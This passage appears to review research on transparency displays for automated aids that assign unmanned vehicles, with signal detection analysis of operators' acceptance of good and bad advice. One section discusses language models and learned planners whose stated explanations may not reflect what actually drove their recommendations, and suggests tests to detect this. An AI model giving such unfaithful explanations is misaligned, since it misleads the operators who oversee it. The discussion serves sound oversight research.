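Another of their designs represents a vehicle's fuel capacity as a block of small squares. Green squares show the fuel needed for each leg of the mission, dark grey squares show the expected reserve, and a red line marks the minimum reserve. When a new task comes up, light blue squares show how much fuel it would use, so the operator can see whether it would cut into the minimum reserve. If the operator changes the vehicle's altitude or speed, the squares show how much fuel this would save.

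A third design compares ways of reassigning vehicles. In the example, giving a new task to Vehicle A delays A's main mission, but not beyond the acceptable period. Giving the task to Vehicle C delays C's main mission until it is no longer useful and disrupts Vehicle B, which has to coordinate with C. An operator who sees this could reject a recommendation to send Vehicle C even if every figure used to produce it were correct.

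Ecological displays could be less helpful when the data are wrong. If a technician removed an aircraft's infrared camera and nobody updated the records, the aircraft's icon would still be large and solid, and an operator couldn't tell from its opacity that the camera was gone. Opening the aircraft's details wouldn't help either if they came from the same records.

Chen and colleagues report that ecological displays consistently helped people in earlier studies understand automated agents and predict what they would do. Those results support the general approach, but not necessarily the designs by Kilgore and Voshell, who had prototyped them with expert advice but had not yet formally evaluated them.

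### Why "level 3" means different things

In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the high-transparency display "broadly" represents SAT level 3 because it shows the projected effects of environmental factors. Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, much of this information could equally belong to level 2, since it shows how the aid calculated its scores. The display doesn't show uncertainty or the probability of success, which are both part of level 3 in the original model.

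The Army's first experiment combined projected outcomes and uncertainty in level 3. The second separated them, showing projected outcomes in one condition and adding uncertainty in another. The least transparent display, which served as the comparison condition, had only level 1 information in the first experiment but already included the aid's reasoning in the second. A benefit from "adding level 3" could therefore come from seeing a calculation worked out, seeing a forecast, or seeing how uncertain the forecast is.

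Displays with the same content can look very different. Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, notes that most visual explanations use text, numbers, icons and symbols, but designers implement them very differently depending on the task. Chen and colleagues describe one display in which a larger icon means an earlier arrival, and another in which it means that the vehicle is a better fit for the plan.

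These differences may explain some of the conflicting results that Bhaskara found in a review of five experiments. In one experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. In another, trust rose when the display included the aid's reasoning, but adding uncertainty made no further difference. Information about uncertainty also coincided with higher usability ratings in one experiment and lower ratings in another. Averaging such results as if every experiment had tested the same "level 3" would be misleading. A more useful comparison would list what each display added, what was wrong with the aid's advice, and whether the added information could have revealed the error.

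### Text, graphics and contrasts

In 2023, Gegoff and colleagues found that participants made faster decisions and reported lower workload with the high-transparency display, even though it contained more information. Some earlier studies had found slower decisions or no reduction in workload. Gegoff and colleagues think their icons and graphs probably explain the difference, because other studies typically used text. That is plausible, but they didn't test a text version of their own display, and the studies also differed in their tasks and the information they provided.

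Graphics are better when the operator has to compare quantities, as with the two bars for time. Text is better for reasons that have no obvious shape or size, such as a promise to keep vehicles out of a village. Text can also be used to describe exceptions precisely, such as a landing site being available only until 14:30.

Chen and colleagues describe an air traffic control study by Bass and others in which showing graphical limits around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than showing a single probability, even when the display also explained the logic behind that probability. Adding the aircraft's projected path didn't significantly improve accuracy further.

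Graphics can also contain too much information. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that uses panels, colours and positions to show five kinds of evidence about risk and trustworthiness. They warn that operators would have many combinations to learn, and that two icons with different meanings might look almost the same.

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review that covers 20 papers on explainability, reports that some of the studies found higher cognitive load or slower performance when people received explanations, particularly several types at once. Others found that heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an AI system, helped people with complex visual tasks. Few vehicle assignments depend on interpreting an image, so the heatmap results may not apply to vehicle supervision.

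Explanations also differ in the information they give. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* distinguishes confidence explanations, which give the aid's confidence in its advice, from feature attributions, which show which observations contributed to a decision. Contrastive explanations show why the aid made one decision instead of another.

The Western Australian graphs are partly contrastive, because they show the two vehicles side by side. In a larger fleet, somebody has to choose which alternative to show. The operator often has the nearest vehicle in mind, which may not be the planner's second choice. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) builds explanations around alternatives that the user provides. The policies it explains come from partially observable Markov decision processes, a mathematical framework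 for planning when the current situation and the results of actions are uncertain.

A contrast can also direct the operator to the errors that would matter most. In the storm mission, an aid that omits the storm gives Vehicle 1 a lead of 6 on time and 4 on discoverability, while Vehicle 2 leads by 2 on fuel. Vehicle 1 seems to win by 90 points to 10. Time and discoverability are worth 45 points each, so if Vehicle 1 fell behind on either, it would lose by 45 to 55. A display could therefore state that the advice would change if Vehicle 1's time were more than 6 higher or its discoverability more than 4 higher. The operator could then look for hazards of that size on its path and would quickly find the storm, which adds 9. The operator could ignore an error in fuel, since Vehicle 2 already has those 10 points.

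*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) uses a dynamic simulator to examine how the type of explanation affects performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Measuring preference separately from performance is useful because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them make better decisions.

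*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* describes an experiment in which an AI agent helped participants diagnose faults in a spacecraft. Diagnostic uncertainty was high in half of the scenarios and low in the other half. Participants performed worse when uncertainty was high, and the most advanced explanations were particularly effective at improving their performance in those scenarios. This is evidence for giving more detailed explanations in difficult cases, but better overall performance doesn't show whether participants became better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

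### When a display can reveal an error

Even a well-designed display can reveal an error only if the error is in information the display shows, the operator has independent data to check that information against, and the display shows the computation that actually produced the advice.

The errors in the Western Australian task meet the first condition by design, because a missing or miscalculated factor always affects something on the high-transparency graph. Overlooking a commander's promise to avoid a village does not meet it, because a graph of time, discoverability and fuel cannot show the promise. A display can draw attention to some gaps of this kind. Chen and colleagues describe a robot that notifies its operator when it lacks information it needs, such as where it could find cover from enemy fire. But designers can program such a notice only for information they know the robot will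 need.

The laboratory task fully meets the second condition, which makes the condition easy to overlook. The map and a separate list of alerts give the correct size of every hazard, and only the aid's figures are wrong. In the field, the map and the planner may well get their weather from the same source. If that source misses a storm, the symbol will be missing from both the map and the graph, and even a careful operator will find that they agree. A pilot's report or a second weather service could reveal the error. Without either, the age of the weather report would at least give the operator a reason for doubt.

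Suppose an aid gives 20 wrong recommendations in 100 missions. Five are wrong because of something outside its formula, six because the shared weather source missed a hazard, and nine because the aid mishandled data that the map shows correctly. An operator who compared the map and the graph in every possible way would find only the last nine, for a correct rejection rate of 0.45. In the Western Australian task, the same operator could reach 1.00. Correct rejection rates from the laboratory may therefore be too high for an aid whose errors have other causes.

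### When the display does not match the computation

The third condition also holds in the Western Australian task, because the graph shows the same faulty scores that lead to the wrong advice. A conventional planner that scores each plan with a formula can meet the condition too, because the software can display the terms it added up. However, when there are too many possible plans to score them all, these terms show why Plan A beat Plan B but not why the search never reached a better Plan C.

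Learned planners are harder to explain. Suppose engineers train a neural network on thousands of past missions to choose a vehicle. The choice may come from a very large number of parameters acting together, with no separate scores for time, discoverability and fuel and no weights of 45, 45 and 10. For the operator's display, the engineers might fit a simpler formula that usually makes the same choices as the network, and show that formula's terms.

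Such a display could describe the mission accurately and still give the wrong reason for the advice. For example, ground vehicles might have done well in rural areas during the training missions because the weather there happened to be good, and the network might have learned to favour them on any rural terrain. It would then recommend UGV 1 for a rural mission on a stormy day. If the simpler formula also favoured UGV 1, by a narrow margin on time and fuel, and the bars matched the map, an operator would find nothing wrong, even if the mission called for something that the formula doesn't measure and the network has never learned. A formula that agreed with the network on 95 per cent of missions would still support a different choice on the other 5 per cent, and some of those could be the unusual missions on which the operator most needs help.

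Feature attributions estimate how much each input affected the network's own output, so they don't need a second formula. In this example, a good attribution would give terrain a large share, which should make an operator suspicious. But attributions are also estimates, and a large share for terrain doesn't show whether the network was right to use it.

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation. A model that receives the orders and the vehicle data as text might reply that UGV 1 is the best choice because it is faster and uses less fuel. If the model writes this reason after the recommendation, the reason can't have influenced the choice. If it reasons in writing first, the text can influence the choice, but so can things the text doesn't mention, such as which vehicle was listed first.

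Designers can test for this by changing one thing at a time. If they swap the order of the vehicles and the model changes its recommendation, the order mattered and the stated reason was incomplete. If they make UGV 1 the slower vehicle and the model still recommends it, speed was probably not decisive, even if it was the stated reason. Running such tests on many missions would show how often the stated reasons are unreliable, but not whether the explanation on the operator's screen is unreliable, unless the software repeated the tests for each recommendation.

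Another option is to use the language model only to turn the commander's written order into weights and restrictions, which a conventional planner could then use to choose the vehicle. The display would show the planner's actual calculation next to the order and the model's weights. If the order put concealment first but the model gave discoverability a weight of only 10, the operator could see the mismatch by comparing the order with the weights.

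## How transparency changes the acceptance of right and wrong advice

Even a display that shows all the evidence of an error can fail if operators do not notice the evidence or act on it. In most experiments on vehicle assignment, people accepted more good advice when they could see more of the aid's reasoning. The results for bad advice were mixed. More transparency helped people reject it in two US Army experiments, made them less likely to reject it in one Australian study, and had no clear effect in a longer series at the University of Western Australia.

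### The US Army experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested one of the two Army displays described earlier. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three versions of the display, and Plan A was wrong on three of the eight. Before each mission, participants monitored their six vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant to the choice.

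The least transparent version showed only the plan, such as a particular boat searching one sector. The next version added the reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic with a wedge for each factor, such as speed or coverage. The most transparent version also showed uncertainty by making some wedges and vehicle icons partly see-through. Its text box might also list unknowns, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

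Bhaskara's review gives the hit and correct rejection rates for the two fuller versions and their gains over the basic one. The other figures in this table come from those rates, which are group averages, so they are only approximate.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Sensitivity (d-prime) | Response bias (c) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.83 | -0.29 | 0.68 |
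| Plan and reasons | 0.87 | 0.67 | 1.57 | -0.34 | 0.80 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 0.89 | 0.81 | 2.10 | -0.17 | 0.86 |

Adding the reasons improved both rates. Adding uncertainty significantly raised the correct rejection rate, by another 14 points, but made only a small, non-significant difference to the hit rate. Bhaskara concludes that the uncertainty information encouraged people to question the advice. They must have become better at telling when to be suspicious, because if they had only become more suspicious in general, they should also have rejected more good advice, and they didn't.

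It isn't obvious how transparency helped people reject wrong advice. The aid was wrong because it lacked a piece of intelligence, and a note about fog doesn't supply it. Perhaps the note prompted people to think back over the messages they had read. If so, they did it quickly, because response times did not increase with transparency. Workload did not increase either.

The gain is also less certain than the percentages suggest, because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display. A rise from 0.67 to 0.81 means that the average participant caught about 0.4 more wrong recommendations per display.

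Participants also trusted the aid's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the basic one. The aid was right on five out of every eight missions throughout, so the extra trust was not justified by any gain in accuracy. It did no visible harm in this case, since the same people also rejected more of the aid's bad advice.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar base defence task to compare three conditions: a map with the vehicles and proposed routes, the same map with the aid's reasoning, and a version that also covered the uncertainties in the plans. Participants performed better and calibrated their trust better in the more transparent conditions, and did not report significantly more workload. They took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

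A 2016 account by the same group, which Bhaskara reviews, describes the sequence mentioned earlier, in which every display included the reasoning and only the last added uncertainty. The last display had the highest hit rates but the lowest usability ratings. Bhaskara notes that the account did not report the statistics needed to judge these differences. Together, the two descriptions make it hard to credit the improvement to any single kind of information.

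The uncertainty statements in the 2016 account were useful because they identified information the aid lacked and then gave the assumption it used instead. For example, the aid might lack information about how long a search for a man would take, and plan on the assumption that the vehicles would find him quickly. An operator who has just read that the man is hiding in dense woodland can see at once that the assumption is doubtful and that a plan with more endurance might be better. A warning that the search time is uncertain would be less helpful if it left out the assumption.

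### When one more fact removed the benefit

A 2016 experiment by Wright, Chen, Barnes and Hancock shows that an extra item of information can have bad effects. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city, and an agent sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw no reason for the recommendation, a second saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw both the reason and the time of the report behind it, such as one hour ago.

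According to Bhaskara, people who saw only the reason accepted significantly less bad advice than people who saw no reason. People who also saw the time of the report accepted more bad advice than those who saw the reason alone, and did not differ significantly from those who saw no reason. All three groups rejected good advice at about the same rate.

Wright and colleagues thought that the time of the report created ambiguity, because participants had to guess whether fog reported an hour earlier had cleared. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may leave people out of the loop and complacent. Ambiguity is the more convincing explanation, because one short line of text seems too little to overload anyone, but the experiment did not test for it separately.

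The ratings in this experiment suggest that choosing displays by asking users what they like is risky. The group that saw only the reason accepted bad advice least often, but it also reported the lowest trust and gave the lowest usability ratings. Trust was highest in the group that saw both the reason and the time.

### A contrary result from Australia

Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles*, also asked participants to accept or reject an aid's choice of vehicle. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that they found increased transparency made people more inclined to agree with the aid, less likely to reject bad advice and less able to tell good advice from bad.

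The loss of sensitivity is the most serious part, because a greater willingness to agree would not by itself lower d-prime. In an invented example, if the hit rate rises from 0.85 to 0.88 while the correct rejection rate falls from 0.70 to 0.55, d-prime falls from about 1.56 to 1.30.

Summaries of the study's findings differ. Van de Merwe and colleagues seem to count it among the studies in which transparency improved decision accuracy. Both summaries could be right if they refer to different steps. For example, accuracy might have risen when the display added the aid's reasons and fallen when it added projected outcomes.

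Even so, differences between the displays are one possible reason for the contrast with the Army results. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, everything on the display was accurate, and the advice was wrong only because the aid had not received some piece of news. An operator who had read the news could trust the display's figures and consider only what was missing. In the Western Australian task, the figures themselves can be wrong, so someone who studies the graph instead of the map may become more convinced of the wrong answer. If the display used by Bhaskara and colleagues worked similarly, more detail could have made good and bad advice look more alike.

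The Army's fullest displays also included reasons for doubt, whereas every bar, outline and label in the Western Australian high-transparency display supports the aid's answer. This difference may matter more than the number of items on the screen. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the version with reasons but no uncertainty produced a correct rejection rate of 0.67, similar to that of the Western Australian participants.

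The aids also differed in how often they were wrong. The Army's aid was wrong on three missions in eight, while most of the Western Australian aids were wrong on one in four or five. People may check more carefully when they expect more errors.

Nobody has separated these explanations. An experiment could do so by giving two groups the same missions and advice, showing only one group statements about uncertain conditions, and varying whether the aid had wrong figures or lacked a message. If uncertainty statements helped only when a message was missing, the Army results would provide little evidence about catching faulty figures.

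### The combined Western Australian results

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* pools the results of six experiments in which researchers in Western Australia compared low and high transparency, four earlier ones and two new ones reported in the paper. The researchers calculated the difference between the two displays in each experiment and gave more weight to the experiments that measured it more precisely. They used a random-effects model, which allows for the true effect to vary between experiments and so gives a more cautious estimate.

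| Measure | High compared with low transparency |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | No significant difference |
| Sensitivity | Higher |
| Tendency to agree with the aid | Stronger |
| Time for correct decisions | Shorter |
| Workload | Lower |
| Trust and usability | Higher |

The averages for time, workload, trust and usability each leave out one experiment, because the researchers had either manipulated decision time or mixed the two displays within a block.

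In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high, using an aid that was right on 75 per cent of missions. High transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity and made participants more inclined to agree with the aid, but had no detectable effect on correct rejections. The paper also describes a 2023 study in which Gegoff and colleagues compared medium with high transparency. High transparency made decisions more accurate overall and helped people reject bad advice from the less reliable of two aids, but it did not reduce misuse of the more reliable one.

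People can become better at telling good advice from bad without rejecting more of the bad. Suppose a new display raises the hit rate of the operator from the earlier section from 0.90 to 0.94 and leaves the correct rejection rate at 0.70. Sensitivity (d-prime) rises from 1.81 to 2.08, because the two rates together show better discrimination. Bias (c) moves from -0.38 to -0.52, because the operator accepts more advice overall. If correct rejections don't change, the higher sensitivity and the stronger bias towards agreeing both follow arithmetically from the higher hit rate, so they are not separate findings.

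A likely reason the display helps mainly with good advice is that, at low transparency, operators have to solve the whole mission themselves in half a minute or less. Some add up the figures wrongly, choose the other vehicle and reject a good plan. At high transparency, they can see how the aid reached its answer and find their own mistake. When the advice is bad, they get no such prompt, because the error is a missing symbol or a wrong number that agrees with everything else on the graph. This would account for the results, but the researchers have not tracked where participants look, and they call for eye-tracking to find out.

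The pooled analysis found no significant difference in correct rejections, but this does not mean that the effect is zero, especially since each participant sees far fewer wrong recommendations than right ones. All six experiments come from one research group and use much the same task, so the average is better evidence about this display than about transparency in general. Sensitivity rose in each of the four earlier experiments, so the drop that Bhaskara and colleagues found is not part of the average.

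### Two experiments with a weaker benefit

The researchers pooled their results partly because the two new experiments had not replicated the earlier success. Both experiments used an aid that was right on 80 per cent of missions, and both included a condition in which participants chose their own transparency level.

In Experiment 1, 73 students completed 100 missions in which transparency alternated at random between low and high, and 50 in which they chose the level themselves. The hit rate was 0.88 with low transparency and 0.92 with high. Sensitivity and decision time did not differ. The correct rejection rate was lowest with high transparency and highest with low, but this difference was not significant.

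The researchers suspected that participants may have already done some of the work the display was meant to save during the six-second preview of the weights and hazards. They also suspected that randomly mixing the displays may have kept participants from settling into a way of using the extra information, because they had to adjust to a different screen from one mission to the next. The second explanation fits the researchers' unpublished data, in which high transparency helped people more if they were better at controlling their attention.

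Experiment 2 removed both features by giving its 88 participants no preview and a separate block of 50 missions with each display. High transparency again raised the hit rate, and this time it also made correct decisions faster. The overall test for sensitivity, which compared all three conditions, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), so the researchers did not compare low and high transparency directly. When they later calculated that difference for the pooled analysis, its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. Whether Experiment 2 failed to show an effect on sensitivity therefore depends partly on the test used, and Experiment 1 is the real exception.

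Among participants in their first block, hit rates, sensitivity and decision times were similar with high and low transparency. Among those in their third block, people with high transparency did better than people with low transparency on all three measures by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Similarly, in Experiment 1, high transparency improved hit rates in the second block but not the first.

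The researchers think people may need consistent practice before they can use the extra information well, for instance to learn which parts of the graph to check and which to skip. They also note that their participants were still improving when the experiment ended. The 2024 experiment gave people 100 missions with each display, twice as many as this one, which may be why its effect was clearer.

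This evidence for a practice effect is suggestive but thin. The third-block comparison is between different people, with only about 29 for each display, and it is one of many such comparisons in the paper. The researchers also can't rule out that the self-selected condition, which the earlier experiments lacked, changed how people used the other two displays. A direct test would keep the same people on one display for several sessions. Until somebody runs one, it would be risky to dismiss a new display after a single short trial, or to assume that operators will benefit from it on their first day.

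### Is the stronger agreement a mistake?

The researchers describe the shift in c from -0.30 to -0.48 in Experiment 1 as a stronger bias towards agreeing with the aid, and they worry that people did not use the display to verify its advice. But some bias towards agreeing is sensible with an aid this reliable, and the formula for the best bias can show whether high transparency made people too biased.

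The formula needs a value for d-prime, which the hit rate and c together imply. With high transparency, z(0.92) is about 1.41. Since c is half the sum of the two z values with the sign reversed, z(false alarm rate) must be 0.96 - 1.41, or about -0.45. That makes d-prime about 1.85 and the correct rejection rate about 0.67. The best c for accuracy is then ln(0.20/0.80)/1.85, or -0.75. The same steps for low transparency give the other column:

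| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (reported) | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| c (reported) | -0.30 | -0.48 |
| Correct rejection rate (implied) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| d-prime (implied) | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Best c for accuracy | -0.79 | -0.75 |
| Accuracy (implied) | 0.85 | 0.87 |

With either display, participants agreed with the aid less often than they should have to make the most correct choices. High transparency brought them closer to the best rate of agreement. Per 100 missions, they rejected about three fewer good recommendations and accepted about one more bad one. This is an improvement if the two mistakes are equally harmful. For these participants they were, on any given mission, because choosing the wrong vehicle lowered their bonus by the same amount whichever mistake led to it, although the loss was larger on high-risk missions. The same change would be harmful overall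 in an operation where accepting a bad plan did more than about three and a half times as much damage as rejecting a good one.

These figures are approximations from group means. Participants differed, so a d-prime calculated from their mean rates is not the same as the mean of their individual d-primes. Because z rises steeply as a hit rate approaches 1, the calculation probably understates how sensitive they were. The best c may therefore be somewhat closer to zero than the value in the table, though it would have to be much closer to change the conclusion.

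Operators can agree with an aid at a sensible rate without having sensible reasons. One operator might compare the map with the graph on every mission and accept the aid's advice in close cases. Another might glance at the green outlines and accept whatever looks tidy, but work out the answer from scratch when the mission looks easy. Both could have the same hit rate and the same c, but only the second would do badly if the aid began to make errors mainly on hard missions.

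There is some evidence that transparency can reduce checking. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots, acting as ground operators, reviewed an automated planner's suggestions for diverting aircraft to other landing sites. With more transparency, the pilots did less to verify the plans. They may have been too easily satisfied, or the display may have already given them the information they would otherwise have had to look up. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what happened when the plan was wrong.

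### The wider literature

In six of the 17 studies reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, participants accepted or rejected proposals from an automated system. In the other eleven, they supervised an automated system or only watched it. Three studies found that transparency improved both the acceptance of correct proposals and the rejection of incorrect ones. Some others found no difference in accuracy, and by the reviewers' count none found a decline. None of the six studies of proposals found a change in workload. One study reported slower responses, two reported faster ones and another found no difference.

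The review's support for the claim that transparency helps people catch bad advice comes largely from one Army research programme. Of the three studies with better rejection rates, two are the Army experiments, which used similar tasks and displays. The third appears to be the study by Bhaskara and colleagues, which other researchers cite for the opposite result. The review seems more favourable on this point than the Western Australian experiments, but its search ended in January 2021, before most of those experiments were published.

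Van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 studies used people with no expertise in the job, usually students or members of the public, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Some studies reported full statistics and others almost none, so the reviewers could not calculate an average effect. They could only compare how many studies found an improvement, which gives an experiment with 10 people the same weight as one with 176.

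The review also shows that people can ignore transparency information or find it distracting. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear control room operators. Operators generally performed better when the displays showed, beside individual automated components, what those components were doing. In another experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant and reported its activities on separate screens. Operators then detected fewer process deviations and verified less system information, possibly because the extra screens drew their attention away from the plant. A vehicle operator could have the same problem if the aid's reasoning appeared on one monitor and the map needed to check it on another.

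*Meta-analysis qualifying and quantifying the benefits of automation transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) converts study results to a common scale and averages them, which a count of studies can't do. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites this meta-analysis, along with the narrative reviews, as evidence that transparency can improve the accuracy of automation use without increasing decision time or workload. Because correct advice is usually much more common than bad advice, average accuracy can rise without any improvement in how people respond to bad advice.

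## How the aid's reliability and the stakes affect checking

An operator who checks the aid's figures against the map on every mission will catch more errors than one who checks occasionally, but will also work harder. How often operators check depends partly on what they expect to gain from it.

### What a check is worth

In both engineers' models of how supervisors monitor instruments and psychologists' models of visual attention, people are more likely to look at information if they expect it to be valuable and it takes little effort to get. Gegoff and colleagues use this expected-value account to explain when operators check automated advice. They note that some theorists think it is sensible to check an aid less once it has a good record.

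A short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of missions on which the advice is correct, s the chance that a check exposes wrong advice, L the loss from sending the wrong vehicle and k the effort of one check, in the same units as the loss. If checking never leads the operator to reject good advice, a check is worth the effort when:

(1 - p) × s × L > k

Suppose that sending the wrong vehicle costs 10 points, and that a check costs 1 point of effort and exposes 80 per cent of wrong recommendations. Over 100 missions, two aids would compare as follows:

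| Aid | Cost if the operator never checks | Cost if the operator always checks | Cheaper policy | Wrong recommendations accepted under that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent reliable | 300 | 60 + 100 = 160 | Always check | 6 |
| 90 per cent reliable | 100 | 20 + 100 = 120 | Never check | 10 |

The operator accepts more bad advice from the better aid. This is reasonable because the total loss is only 100 points, compared with 160 for the other aid. A commander who loses points for wrong vehicles but not for the operator's effort would want checks in both cases.

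Higher stakes should make operators check again. If they lost 30 points for choosing the wrong vehicle, they would lose 300 points by never checking the 90 per cent reliable aid and 160 by always checking it. Easier checks should have the same effect. If a transparency display halved the effort of a check, operators would lose 70 points by always checking this aid with the original stakes, compared with 100 by never checking. But a display could also discourage checking if a neat graph made operators feel that the checking had already been done.

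Operators don't do this calculation on each mission, and they rarely check everything or nothing. They may check only the capability with the highest weight, or only the missions that look odd. The account is most useful for predicting whether operators will check more or less when reliability, stakes or effort change.

### Comparing a 65 per cent and a 90 per cent reliable aid

In 2023, Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency could counteract the disuse of a less reliable aid and the misuse of a more reliable one. They randomly assigned 193 participants to four groups, each with medium or high transparency and an aid that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable. The instructions described the 65 per cent aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90 per cent aid as highly reliable but not perfect.

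Each participant completed 120 missions. Ninety of these were identical for both aids, including the advice and whether it was correct, so the researchers could check that harder missions in one group did not explain their results. Hits are counted using the strict definition given earlier, which also required participants to judge the aid's information correctly.

The table shows the averages for each display and each aid:

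| Measure | Medium transparency | High transparency | 65 per cent reliable aid | 90 per cent reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 18.0 | 13.5 | 17.2 | 14.3 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 68.7 |

High transparency also lowered workload, from 57.6 to 53.0, but did not affect trust. Trust averaged 2.30 out of 5 for the less reliable aid and 3.14 for the more reliable one, with no significant difference in workload. On the expected-value account, workload should have been lower with the more reliable aid, because less checking should mean less work. Neither reliability nor transparency changed how confident participants were in their correct decisions.

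With medium transparency, participants with the less reliable aid scored about one standard deviation lower on hits than those with the more reliable one, but with high transparency the difference was not significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that high transparency removed the disuse associated with the less reliable aid, because participants could judge each recommendation on its own evidence as well as on the aid's record.

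The strict definition of a hit makes this conclusion less certain. A participant who correctly chose Plan A but judged accurate information to be inaccurate would lose the hit despite rejecting no good advice. People who have been warned about an aid may well make that mistake more often, especially with medium transparency, where they have to do arithmetic to check a score. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better understanding of the aid's figures rather than greater acceptance of its advice. The pattern did hold for the 90 identical missions.

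High transparency gave people no visible help in catching the more reliable aid's errors. The correct rejection rate for that aid was 0.65 with high transparency and 0.67 with medium transparency. Among participants with high transparency, the rate was higher for the less reliable aid, at 0.76. With medium transparency, reliability made no significant difference.

This finding is weaker than the one about hits. Averaged over all four groups, neither reliability nor transparency significantly affected correct rejections, and the effect of reliability did not depend significantly on the display (p = 0.12). The reported p of 0.02 for the difference between 0.76 and 0.65 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The more reliable aid also had faulty information on only 12 missions, so each participant's correct rejection rate for it came from 12 decisions at most.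 A later paper from the group reports that high transparency helped people reject the less reliable aid's bad advice, but this is uncertain for the same reasons.

Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants with high transparency scrutinised the display less when the aid was reliable. The decision times fit this explanation, since correct decisions were fastest in the group with both high transparency and the reliable aid. But these participants still rejected about two-thirds of the bad advice, so they can't have stopped checking. At these rates, the more reliable aid would still lead to fewer mistakes. Over 100 missions, an operator would accept three or four bad recommendations from an aid that was wrong on 10, and about seven from an aid that was wrong on 30.

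The correct rejection rate can also fall without any drop in checking. Under the signal detection formula given earlier, an operator should need stronger evidence to reject advice from a more reliable aid. For example, an operator with a d-prime of 2 might check every mission equally carefully and choose the most accurate criterion for each aid. With a 70 per cent reliable aid, the best c is -0.42 and the correct rejection rate is 0.72. With a 90 per cent reliable aid, the best c is -1.10 and the rate is only 0.46. The fall from 0.76 to 0.65 could therefore reflect less checking, a change in how people weighed what they found, or both.

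### Reliability in other tasks

Gegoff and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had varied both reliability and transparency. In one, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) asked participants to supervise a simulated swarm, a large group of vehicles that the operator directs as a whole. The aid was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, with or without transparency information. Participants with the more reliable aid trusted it more and accepted more good advice, but they also accepted more bad advice and more advice they hadn't verified. The expected-value account predicts this pattern, and the finding about verification supports it more strongly than a change in bad decisions alone would. Transparency improved accuracy and trust by similar amounts at both levels of reliability, so it didn't specifically counteract the misuse of the more reliable aid.

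The other study, by Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), used a robotic squad member whose advice was right 67 or 100 per cent of the time. Trust rose with reliability, but the researchers found no other effects. Researchers also cannot test whether people catch an aid's errors when the aid is always right.

People can adjust their checking to an aid's reliability only if they have some idea of how reliable it is. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers on a simulated warehouse task. Participants were told that their aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable, but everyone's aid was 75 per cent reliable. Those told 60 or 75 per cent underestimated its reliability even after using it, while those told 90 per cent gave more accurate estimates. Evidently, what people are told about an aid can still affect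 their estimates after they have used it. In the 2023 vehicle experiment, the two groups received different descriptions as well as different aids, so some of the effect of reliability may have come from the descriptions.

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on a much simpler task, in which participants decided whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. An aid suggested the answer and was right on either 82 or 50 per cent of trials. When each aid had a separate session, people responded more slowly with the 50 per cent aid than with no aid. In a second experiment, which mixed aids of different reliability at random, an aid's reliability affected performance less, and whether the particular suggestion was right mattered more. An operator who gets advice from several planners could similarly struggle to keep track of which one needs closer checking.

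In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 participants for being wrong more than half the time when the better aid misled them on difficult shapes, taking this as a sign that they were not engaged in the task. But people who follow a good aid's wrong advice are the ones a study of misuse needs to examine, and excluding them would make misuse look rarer than it is.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a threshold of about 70 to 75 per cent reliability, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one. The 65 per cent reliable aid in the vehicle experiment may have been close to this threshold, since it recommended the right vehicle more often than that figure suggests. The experiment had no comparable block of missions without an aid, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone.

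### Raising the cost of a mistake

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) observed participants' checking directly. Participants used an imperfect aid to assign vehicles to missions. They could verify its advice with a calculator, but paid a financial penalty if they did. A separate payment scheme made some decisions riskier than others.

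On high-risk missions, participants verified the advice more often, were more likely to reject it when it was wrong, and reported higher workload. These results fit the formula, in which a larger loss L justifies more effort. They are also good evidence that people adjust their checking from one mission to the next, since the same aid advised them at both levels of risk.

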